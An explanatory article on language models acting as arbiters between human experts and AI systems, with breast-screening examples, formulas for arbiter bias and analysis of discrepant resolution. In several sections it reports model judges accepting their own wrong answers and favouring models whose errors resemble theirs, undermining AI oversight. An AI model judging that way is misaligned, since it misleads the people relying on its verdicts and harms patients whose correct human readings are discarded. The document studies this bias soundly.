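# Language models as arbiters between human experts and AI

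## How a disagreement reaches an arbiter

When a human expert and an AI system give different answers on the same case, a third party, the arbiter, has to decide which answer stands. A case that needs an arbiter is called a contested case. Arbiters used to be people, usually colleagues of the expert, but increasingly they are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Such an arbiter may share a developer, training data or habits of phrasing with the AI whose answer is in dispute. It therefore matters whether the arbiter is biased toward the AI, and how that bias affects the decisions and the figures people use to measure AI systems.

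Breast screening is the clearest example of the problem, because arbitration there is routine. Suppose a woman of 58 has a screening mammogram. A radiologist looks at the four images, sees nothing suspicious and would invite her back for routine screening in three years. An AI system processes the same images and flags a small patch in the left breast. Somebody then has to decide whether to call her in for more tests.

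Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had arbiters make thousands of such decisions using past mammograms from two London centres, with a Google system as the second reader. Working in pairs, the arbiters looked at the woman's current images and then any from her previous screening, before seeing the radiologist's opinion and the AI's boxes at the same time. They knew which opinion came from the AI. The boxes had no scores, so the arbiters could not tell a near-certain finding from a marginal one. Each pair then agreed on a grade from 1 to 5 for each breast, where 3 or more meant recall.

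### Double reading and its tie-breaks

In double reading, two trained readers assess the same mammogram, generally without conferring, so that one can catch cancers the other misses. They will sometimes disagree, so a screening service needs a rule for handling those cases.

The simplest rule is to recall a woman if either reader says so. This needs no arbiter, but it turns every false alarm by either reader into a recall, which the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) treat as unavoidable under that rule. A service can instead send disputed mammograms to a third reader, who decides alone, or hold a consensus meeting, in which the two readers discuss the case until they agree. Some services convene a small panel. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), no longer in force, allowed for both a single arbiter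 and a panel. Its criteria for either were reading more than 5,000 films a year, experience in breast screening, work in the clinics that examine recalled women, and regular review of cancers that screening had missed.

When an AI replaces one of the two experts, a consensus meeting in the original sense is no longer possible, because the AI cannot argue for its box. In Warren and colleagues' study, the members of each pair reached a consensus with each other, not with an AI.

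Services also differ in which cases they send to an arbiter. One of the two London centres sent only disagreements, while the other sent every woman whom at least one reader wanted to recall, including those whom both did. Under both rules, the arbiter never sees a woman whom both readers cleared. Compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flags, an arbiter can only remove women from the recall list, which is why Public Health England could write that an arbiter "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". Two readers and an arbiter may well still find more cancers than one reader working alone, because the second reader adds women to the recall list.

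### How anyone knows who was right

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Both are needed because a reader who flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Arbitration can change both sensitivity and specificity. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. The first reader flags 8 of the 10 and clears 940 of the 990 healthy women, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 95%. A second reader flags one more cancer and 30 more healthy women. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of about 92%. An arbiter then reviews the disputed cases and clears 40 healthy women and, by mistake, one woman with cancer. This raises specificity to about 96% but returns sensitivity to 80%. Compared with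 the first reader alone, the second reading and arbitration detect no more cancers but recall 10 fewer healthy women.

All of this assumes that someone knows which women have cancer. The reference standard is the evidence that people agree to treat as the truth about a case. Warren and colleagues counted a case as positive if pathology confirmed a cancer within 39 months of the mammogram, and as negative if both that mammogram and another at least 24 months later were normal (women near the upper age limit for screening did not need the later one). The long window affects who counts as right. If the arbiters send the 58-year-old home and she finds a lump two years later, hers becomes an AI-right case, meaning a contested case in which the AI turns out to be correct, even though nobody could have known that on the day. If she stays well, it is a human-right case.

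A recall soon produces evidence, through further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, but sending a woman home produces none for years. An arbiter who wrongly overrules the AI by sending her home may therefore learn of the mistake very late, or never.

### Who should have the last word

Ethicists have argued about what clinicians should do when an AI system contradicts their judgment. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, start from a CT scan that a physician judges normal and an AI system marks as abnormal. They identify three answers in the literature and find each unsatisfactory.

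One answer is to defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch hold that a clinician with access to a superior system ought, on epistemic grounds, to align with it, though they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Grote and Berens make a milder claim. When a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree with equal confidence, they think deferring to the algorithm looks reasonable, since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often inflate claims about AI accuracy, and that the clinician has met the patient, has years of trained intuition and must answer for the decision. An algorithm trained on experts' opinions can also pick up their mistakes along with their skill.

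By contrast, law and professional guidance favour letting humans overrule AI. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization asks for the same in medicine. But the power to overrule comes with no instructions about when to use it. A clinician who dislikes machines could use it every time, which would leave little point in having the AI. As a cautionary example, Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 roller coaster accident at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that this setting is very different from a hospital, and they know of little documentation of similar harm in medicine.

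Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" requires a second physician's opinion when an AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility on equal terms, while a doctor and an AI cannot. But another opinion takes time that an emergency may not allow, and the second physician may disagree with both the first physician and the AI. The rule also requires no review when the physician and the AI agree, although both can be wrong.

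Pozzi and colleagues do not want a standard protocol. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung has a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the doctor prefers to watch and wait, and the doctor might sensibly end up prescribing a short course, which neither had proposed. This is persuasive for treatment but much less so for screening, where the letter is either sent or not. Their observation that a disagreement may come from different evidence, rather than an error on either side, still applies to screening. Google's system did not analyse earlier mammograms but the arbiters did, so a pair who clear the woman because the patch has looked the same for years are using evidence the AI did not have.

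Strictly, Kempt and Nagel's argument is for a *human* third opinion, because a language model can give reasons in fluent prose but cannot share the responsibility.

### The language model as judge

A language-model judge is a language model asked to score, rank or choose between answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. Its purpose was to compare chatbots cheaply by using a model in place of human raters. A user can turn such a judge into an arbiter simply by giving it an expert's answer and an AI's answer to compare.

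The task can take several forms, and they are not interchangeable.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question and both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes this as a mapping from an instruction and a pair of responses to a selection. Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues suggest asking twice with the order reversed and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. A tie leaves the disagreement unresolved, which is a problem when someone has to decide whether to recall a patient.

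**Scoring each answer alone.** The judge sees one answer at a time and scores it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a prompt template in which the judge gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The arbitration upholds the AI if its answer scores higher than the expert's. The order of the answers no longer matters, but the coarse scale can hide small differences between good answers, and scores may shift when the judge model changes. The template also lets clarity make up for inaccuracy, which is unsuitable for settling questions of fact.

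Zheng and colleagues worried that a wrong answer could mislead a judge even on a problem it could solve alone. To address this, they proposed two ways to have the judge answer the problem before grading. It can answer and grade in a single pass, or it can answer in a separate step, without seeing the candidate answers, and have its answer included in the grading prompt as a reference.

This last form is close to marking an exam with an answer key when the reference answer comes from a trustworthy outside source. A contested case has no such answer, because one would already have settled the disagreement. The judge uses its own answer instead, so the arbitration becomes close to a vote among the expert, the AI and a second AI. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the expert will often be outvoted when the AI is wrong.

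Language models already serve as arbiters, or in roles close to it. *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026) tried GPT-5 alongside two human reviewers who were deciding which studies belonged in orthopaedic reviews. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, a clinician and an AI system each diagnosed a case independently. The AI, though a party to any disagreement, then wrote a summary of where the two agreed and differed, with comments.

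### What the decision is for

An arbiter's mistake costs something different depending on why anyone wanted the case settled.

In a live case, like the mammogram, a mistake harms one person, who is either recalled unnecessarily or sent home with a cancer. Mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out, because a false alarm for one woman does nothing for another whose tumour was missed.

When the aim is to correct a label in a dataset, a mistake stays in the data and affects everyone who later uses the data to train or test a system. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes correcting labels in datasets about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unsupported statements. Where the existing label and two language models did not all agree, two people reviewed the case with access to the models' reasons. If the people could not reach consensus, the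 decision went to a majority of five votes, one each for the old label, the two models and the two people. On a yes-or-no label, the models' side therefore wins three to two whenever both models reject the old label and the two people disagree.

For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed findings that a language model had suggested. Choosing "Agree All" left the model's list unchanged, while disagreeing took extra work. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three language models each supplied a label, the majority label was used, and humans then reviewed inconsistent samples.

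Scoring an AI against experts is different because no patient's care depends on the individual verdict. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used a group of language models to monitor a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, and its adjudication concentrated on scans where the radiologist and the detector truly differed or where the language models had failed. Scattered mistakes do little harm in this setting, because an arbiter that wrongly credits the detector ten times and wrongly faults it ten times leaves the total score unchanged. A consistent bias in one direction distorts the score that a hospital consults before buying. The project's researchers acknowledge that the radiologists had access to the detector's output when they read the scans, so the human side of the comparison was not fully independent of the AI.

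### What "favouring the AI" can mean

People who say an arbiter favours the AI may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean only that the arbiter sides with the AI more often than with the human, which is not a fault in itself. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 contested cases, a perfect arbiter will side with it 70 times.

People who say an arbiter favors the AI may mean that it upholds the AI more often than the AI deserves. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, an arbiter that sides with it in 85 has wrongly overruled the human at least 15 times. Establishing this requires a reference standard, not just a count of verdicts. A measure called arbiter bias then compares how often the arbiter upholds each side when that side is right.

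Or they may mean that the arbiter prefers the AI's style, including its length, orderly layout and phrasing. A related tendency is self-preference, where a judge rates its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. Style can push verdicts away from the truth, but it does not have to. There is hardly any style to prefer when the AI only draws a box on an X-ray, but there is plenty in a written diagnosis. The effects of style and quality are also hard to separate in an experiment because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing how good the answer is.

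## The arithmetic of arbitration

On a yes/no question, four rates are enough to calculate how an arbiter affects final decisions. Let h be the human's accuracy and a the AI's. Let s be the rate at which the arbiter sides with the AI in AI-right cases, and t the rate at which it sides with the human in human-right cases. Arbiter bias is s − t. An arbiter that recognises correct answers equally well from both sides has a bias of 0, and one that always sides with the AI has a bias of 1.

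When only two answers are possible, a disagreement means that exactly one party is right. Suppose that the human and the AI err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The AI alone is then right in a(1 − h) of all cases and the human alone in h(1 − a). The AI is therefore right in this share of contested cases:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

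If an AI is right with probability a, a human expert is right with probability h, and their errors are independent, then the probability that only the AI is right is a(1 − h), and the probability that only the expert is right is h(1 − a). The first minus the second is a − h, so whenever the AI is more accurate, it is right in more than half of the cases where exactly one of them is right.

If answers on which both parties agree stand without review, final accuracy is:

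ha + a(1 − h)s + h(1 − a)t

The term ha covers the cases in which both are right. The other two terms are the contested cases that the arbiter settles correctly.

### What overall accuracy hides

In an example with 4,000 cases, the human has accuracy h = 0.85 and the AI has accuracy a = 0.90. Both are right in 3,060 cases. Both are wrong in 60, and those mistakes stand because nobody disputes them. They disagree on the remaining 880 cases (22%), of which the AI is right in 540 (61%) and the human in 340.

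| Arbiter | s | t | Bias | Correct human answers discarded (of 340) | Correct AI answers discarded (of 540) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 68 | 108 | 94.1% |
| Biased | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 170 | 27 | 93.6% |
| Biased, slightly sharper | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 149 | 27 | 94.1% |
| Always sides with the AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 340 | 0 | 90.0% |

The biased arbiter discards half of the human's correct dissents, while the even-handed one discards a fifth. Their final accuracies differ by only half a percentage point, because the biased arbiter makes up most of the loss by rarely overruling the AI when the AI is right. In a test on 1,000 cases, chance alone can move measured accuracy by about 1.5 points either way, so the gap would be easy to miss. If t rises from 0.50 to 0.56, the gap disappears.

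This matters even when the totals are equal, because the 340 cases where the human is right are the only ones in which the human can improve on the AI. A hospital that pays for a human reader and then uses a biased arbiter loses half the benefit of that reader.

The even-handed arbiter sides with the AI in 57% of contested cases, slightly less often than the AI is right. The biased arbiter does so in 78%. It is right in 75% of its verdicts for the AI and 86% of its verdicts for the human. When an arbiter known to favor the AI sides with the human, the human is therefore very probably right.

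In practice, humans and AI systems seldom err independently, because some cases are hard for everyone. If both were wrong in 200 of the 4,000 cases instead of 60, with the same accuracies, only 600 cases would be contested, so fewer mistakes would reach the arbiter. The AI would be right in 67% of the contested cases.

### Bias without any liking for style

A blind arbiter answers the question before seeing either party's answer, then upholds whichever party it matches. It too can be heavily biased. If it repeats half of the AI's mistakes, it upholds the human in only half of human-right cases, so t is 0.50. Likewise, s is 1 minus the rate at which it repeats the human's mistakes. Its bias is therefore the rate at which it repeats the AI's mistakes minus the rate at which it repeats the human's.

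Hiding names, removing formatting and swapping the order of the answers cannot reduce this kind of bias, because names, formatting and order did not contribute to it.

The extreme case is an arbiter that is the same model as the AI. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. When a model answered wrongly, they had it answer again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one. A blind arbiter of this kind would have a t of at most about 0.21.

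Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', even after allowing for how lenient it was in general and how plausible each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for its own answers.

### How often models share mistakes

Using a different model as arbiter should help, but how much depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently agree on 82% of yes/no questions.

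*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

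*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts chance agreement. Its measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. For questions with n options, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability.

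They also had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. The study is correlational, so it does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but the blind-arbiter calculation shows why it would.

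Newer models' errors are at least as correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT, Claude and Grok models which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

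The correlation between two models' errors, together with their error rate, gives a value for t. If both models are wrong at rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, each repeats a share e + ρ(1 − e) of the other's mistakes. With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, that is about 60%. A blind arbiter from this group would have a t of about 0.40 when judging another member's answers, which is worse than that of the biased arbiter in the worked example.

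Choosing an arbiter from another developer helps surprisingly little:

- *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between vision-language models of the same family and 0.53 between families, measured on whether each model got each question right.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two draws from one model and 0.59 between different models, with no clear extra similarity within families.
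- Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges correlated at 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

These correlations measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But in each study, most of the shared error remained after switching to a different model family.

Question difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation between judges. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did, the correlation between frontier judges on those 400 pairs hardly changed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) likewise found that difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy of a nine-model panel on its main dataset, or 14% with a finer breakdown. The nine judges came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard formula, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] for k judges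 with average error correlation ρ, they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so even a unanimous panel of model arbiters can be wrong fairly often.

A much weaker model is a more independent arbiter but a less accurate one. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier and small open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were only 66% accurate. If we use their error rates in the worked example and assume that the arbiter shares no errors with the human, a weak arbiter has an s of about 0.67 and a t of about 0.57. Its bias is only 0.10, but final accuracy is about 90.4%. A frontier arbiter with an s of about 0.96 and a t of 0.40 reaches 93.0% despite a bias of 0.56.

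These studies did not measure how often models repeat human experts' mistakes, which is also an input to the bias formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an indirect hint. It found that the forecasting errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average. Errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If humans share so few errors even with each other, we can infer that a model probably repeats fewer of an expert's mistakes than of another model's.

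### When leaning toward the AI is rational

If the AI is the better reader, an arbiter that cannot tell who is right should side with it. A good arbiter would therefore favor the AI somewhat, and the question is how much.

In the worked example, the odds that the AI is right in a contested case are 540 to 340, or about 1.6 to 1, before the arbiter has looked at anything. Under Bayes' rule, the arbiter multiplies these odds by the strength of its own evidence, which is how many times as likely that evidence would be if the AI were right than if the human were. To make the fewest mistakes, the arbiter should uphold the AI whenever the result is above 1, so it should side with the human only if its evidence favours the human by more than 1.6 to 1.

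Suppose the arbiter's only evidence is its own blind answer, which is right 80% of the time and independent of both parties. That answer favours one side by 4 to 1, which always outweighs the 1.6 to 1 odds in favour of the AI. The arbiter should therefore follow its own answer every time, with no bias. If its answer were right less than 61% of the time, the arbiter should ignore it and always uphold the AI.

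A moderate lean makes sense when an arbiter is surer in some cases than in others, as most are. A standard model from the study of perception treats the arbiter's evidence as a score. The scores follow one bell curve when the AI is right and another, centred lower, when the human is right. The arbiter upholds the AI when the score passes a cutoff. For an arbiter as discerning as the even-handed one, the best cutoff gives s = 0.87 and t = 0.71. This rational bias of about 0.15 raises final accuracy only from 94.1% to 94.3%.

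In this model, the arbiter with s = 0.95 and t = 0.50 can tell who is right almost exactly as well as the even-handed one, but its cutoff is set as though the AI were right in 79% of contested cases, when the true figure is 61%. Moving the cutoff would fix that. It would help much less with a bias that comes from shared errors, because an arbiter that confidently makes the same mistake as the AI would usually still side with it.

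How far an arbiter should lean towards one side also depends heavily on who the other party is. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, most of them fairly weak. They looked at cases in which exactly one answer was right. On a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time, and on a test of factual knowledge it did so 73% of the time.

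Together, the two maths figures imply that Qwen was the correct party roughly 24 times or more for every time its opponent was. At those odds, even very strongly favouring Qwen may be the most accurate policy. Against a human expert, where the odds are 1.6 to 1, the same policy would be a serious mistake. An arbiter that learned how far to trust AI answers by comparing them with weak ones has learned the wrong odds for a dispute with a specialist. Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way if the AI does badly on some group of patients, because the arbiter needs the odds for the kind of case in dispute.

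**Unequal mistakes.** So far, every mistake has counted the same. If wrongly overruling the human is k times as bad as wrongly overruling the AI, the arbiter should uphold the AI only when the odds that the AI is right are above k to 1.

In practice, how bad a mistake is usually depends on the answer, not on who gave it. A missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, whichever reader raised the alarm. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 women, the second reader added 31 to the recall list, of whom one had cancer. An arbiter with no further evidence should recall all 31 only if it considers a missed cancer more than 30 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. An arbiter that weights missed cancers heavily enough will lean toward the AI when the AI raises the alarm and toward the human when the human does. An average over both situations could hide this, so it is better to calculate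 s and t separately for each.

### Questions with many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the parties can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and each party, when wrong, picks a wrong option at random. If the human is 60% accurate and the AI 70%, the AI alone is right in 28% of cases and the human alone in 18%. Both are wrong in 12%. In a third of those they agree, so nobody notices the error. In the other two thirds, or 8% of all cases, they give different wrong answers. Neither party is therefore right in about 15% of the cases where they disagree.

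Final accuracy gains a new term:

ha + a(1 − h)s + h(1 − a)t + wr

Here w is the share of cases with two different wrong answers, and r is the rate at which the arbiter rejects both and supplies the right one. An arbiter that has to choose one of the two answers has r = 0, so in this example it can never do better than 88%.

The same limit applies to any number of candidates. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no method of choosing among answers can be right when all of them are wrong. On one set of maths problems, all 67 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. When models had to write answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, the all-wrong rate rose to 12.7%. Most contested cases in professional work resemble questions that require a written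 answer.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

A blind arbiter can now also give an answer that matches neither party. Kim and colleagues report enough to estimate how often this happens. On the four-option questions, a typical pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 60% of cases that both got wrong, and in 24% of cases that at least one got wrong. If the two are equally accurate, then when one errs, the other repeats the same wrong answer about 34% of the time, gives a different wrong answer 23% of the time and is right 43% of the time. In human-right cases,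 an arbiter with these rates would have t = 0.43 but would side with the AI only 34% of the time. A low t can therefore reflect confusion as well as bias, so anyone reporting t on such questions should also say how often the arbiter matched neither party.

Cases where neither the expert nor the AI is right are still useful for testing an arbiter for bias. If it has to choose between two equally bad answers and regularly chooses the AI's, the AI's accuracy can't explain the preference.

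### Estimating s and t

Estimating s and t requires contested cases with a reference standard. For n cases in which the human was right, the 95% margin of error on t is about 1.96 × √[t(1 − t)/n]. With 150 such cases and t = 0.50, the margin is ±0.08, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.58. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

Human-right cases are scarcer than AI-right cases when the AI is the better reader. In the worked example they make up 8.5% of all cases, so finding 150 means starting with about 1,760 cases and verifying the roughly 390 that are contested, of which about 240 would be AI-right. The estimate for the biased arbiter would be 0.45 ± 0.085, which would rule out both an even-handed arbiter and one with a rational lean of 0.15. Distinguishing a bias of 0.15 from one of 0.20 would take more than 1,000 verified contested cases.

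Screening needs far larger numbers because cancer is rare. In the hypothetical group, for every 1,000 women, the second reader caught one cancer that the first had missed. Collecting 150 such cancers would take 150,000 women and years of follow-up.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study a closely related problem. Their judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect, with a separate hit rate for each kind, and they use the two rates to correct a model's measured accuracy. Their sampling advice also applies here. Because the simple margin is unreliable when a rate is near 0 or 1, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before calculating. They also recommend a pilot of about ten cases of each kind to see where more verified cases would help most.

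For the biased arbiter, the estimate of t is much less certain than that of s for the same number of cases, so the best split is about 2.3 human-right cases for each AI-right one. With 300 verified cases, this split narrows the margin on the bias only from ±0.087, for an even split, to ±0.081, so finding more cases matters more than how they are split.

Running the arbiter repeatedly on the same cases can't replace finding new ones. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses using ten judges, a test that treated every vote as independent evidence found a significant difference in 79% of their samples, while a test that counted each pair of responses once found one in 52%. Ten runs on 15 human-right cases produce 150 verdicts, but if the arbiter mostly gives the same verdict on every run of a case, the margin on t is still close to ±0.25.

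## Why checking only the disagreements distorts measured accuracy

Verifying every case is expensive, so an evaluator may check only those where the AI and the experts disagree. The evaluator sends these cases to an arbiter, then recalculates the accuracy of both the AI and the experts, treating the arbiter's verdicts as the truth. Medical laboratories were doing the same with diagnostic tests by 1984, and statisticians have criticized the practice since 1996.

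### Retesting the mismatches

Laboratories call the practice of checking only the disagreements between two tests discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. A laboratory usually evaluates a new test by comparing it with an older reference test, which makes mistakes of its own. When the new test is right and the old one is wrong, the comparison counts this as an error by the new test. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity of 98% would appear to be 67%. To correct for this, the laboratory runs a third test, the resolver, on the samples where the first two disagree, and takes its result as the truth.

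Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, work through an example with chlamydia samples from 324 people. The reference was cell culture and the new test was an enzyme immunoassay. Both tests were positive in 20 samples and negative in 294. The new test alone was positive in 7, and culture alone in 3. Measured against culture, the new test had a sensitivity of 20/23, or 87.0%, and a specificity of 294/301, or 97.7%.

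The resolver was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA. It was positive in 4 of the 7 samples that only the new test had flagged, and negative in 1 of the 3 that only culture had flagged. Reclassifying those five samples raised sensitivity to 24/26 (92.3%) and specificity to 295/298 (99.0%). Neither figure could have fallen, because an apparent error by the new test is recounted as correct when the resolver agrees with it, and nothing changes when the resolver agrees with the reference.

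The 294 samples that were negative on both tests also had PCR results, and two were positive. Discrepant analysis would have missed both. If every sample positive by culture or PCR counts as infected, there were 29 infections, of which the new test detected 24, or 82.8%. That figure would have been 88.9% if PCR had found no infections among the 294, and 66.7% if it had found nine. When a disease is rare, a few overlooked infections among the agreed negatives can change sensitivity greatly while hardly affecting specificity.

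### A coin as the resolver

Hadgu raised the first objections in 1996. The central one, as Alonzo and Pepe describe it, is that the standard for judging the new test depends on that test's own results, because those results determine which samples are checked again. Several statisticians, including Miller in *Bias in Discrepant Analysis* (1998), showed that sensitivity and specificity come out too high even when the resolver is perfect, because samples that both tests got wrong are still counted as correct.

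Settling the disputed samples by coin toss would raise the new test's apparent sensitivity and specificity, even though a coin toss contains no information about infection. Suppose that, out of 1,000 samples, the new test and the reference test are both positive in 80 and both negative in 880, and each is positive alone in 20. Measured against the reference test, the new test has a sensitivity of 80/100, or 80%, and a specificity of 880/900, or 97.8%. If a coin toss decides each of the 40 disputed samples, then on average 10 of the new test's apparent false positives are reclassified as true positives, and 10 of its apparent false negatives as true negatives. Sensitivity rises to 90/100, or 90%, and specificity to 890/900, or 98.9%, which halves the new test's apparent error rates.

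### When resolving helps

Green and colleagues (1998) asked when the bias is small enough to accept. According to Alonzo and Pepe's summary of their answer, an imperfect resolver can make the bias even larger, but the resolved figures are sometimes still closer to the truth than those from a direct comparison with a flawed reference.

In an example from Hawkins and colleagues with 3,000 hypothetical samples, a new test has an apparent sensitivity of 90% against the reference. Applying a perfect resolver to a random sample from each of the four combinations of results gives an estimate of 95.6%. With their numbers, resolving only the disagreements would have given 98.6%, which is 3 points too high, while the raw figure is almost 6 points too low. Neither method is reliably less biased, and a laboratory that has checked only the disagreements can't tell which one is less biased in its case.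 Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, were also surprised to find that discrepant analysis was the best of the methods they compared in some scenarios.

This defence is weakest when the resolver makes the same kinds of mistakes as the new test, a particular concern for Alonzo and Pepe. A language-model arbiter has this problem if it shares errors with the AI.

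The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed with the critics. Its draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) finds no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from resolved disagreements alone, even with a perfect resolver, and tells manufacturers not to present the revised table. It also says that repeating the new test on disputed samples gives no useful information about performance, which would rule out using a second run of the same AI as the arbiter.

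Laboratories can still investigate disagreements if they keep the results separate from the main accuracy figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), a study of a test for infected joints, reports the results of further tests on disputed samples but does not recalculate sensitivity or specificity.

### The same arithmetic for an AI

Suppose a human and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, each is right on 90% of them, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 810 questions and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the remaining 180, with the AI right on 90 and the human right on the other 90.

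The contested cases go to an arbiter that upholds the AI in 95% of the cases where the AI is right (s = 0.95) and the human in 50% of the cases where the human is right (t = 0.50). Of the 90 cases where the AI is right, the arbiter decides 85.5 for the AI and 4.5 for the human. Of the 90 where the human is right, it decides 45 for each. In total, it decides 130.5 contested cases for the AI and 49.5 for the human.

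The evaluator counts all 820 agreed answers as correct for both. The AI's score is therefore 820 + 130.5 = 950.5, or 95%, and the human's is 820 + 49.5 = 869.5, or 87%. A hospital reading those figures would conclude that the human makes more than twice as many mistakes as the AI, when they actually make the same number.

| Arbiter | Contested cases awarded to AI | Contested cases awarded to human | AI's measured accuracy | Human's measured accuracy | Final answers that are correct |
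|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95, t = 0.50 | 130.5 | 49.5 | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Perfect | 90 | 90 | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| Coin | 90 | 90 | 91% | 91% | 90% |

A perfect arbiter awards each party the 90 cases it got right, so each scores 910. The extra percentage point comes entirely from the 10 cases that both got wrong. Flipping a coin also gives each party 90 cases, but half of the verdicts are wrong. Each party wins 45 cases it got wrong and loses 45 it got right, and these errors cancel out because the two are equally accurate. Two evaluations could therefore both report 91%, one with labels that are 99% correct and the other with labels no more accurate than either party's own answers.

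The two measured accuracies always add up to 182% here, because the arbiter only decides how to divide the 180 contested cases. When the parties are equally accurate, the gap between their scores is the contested share times the arbiter bias, which is 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points.

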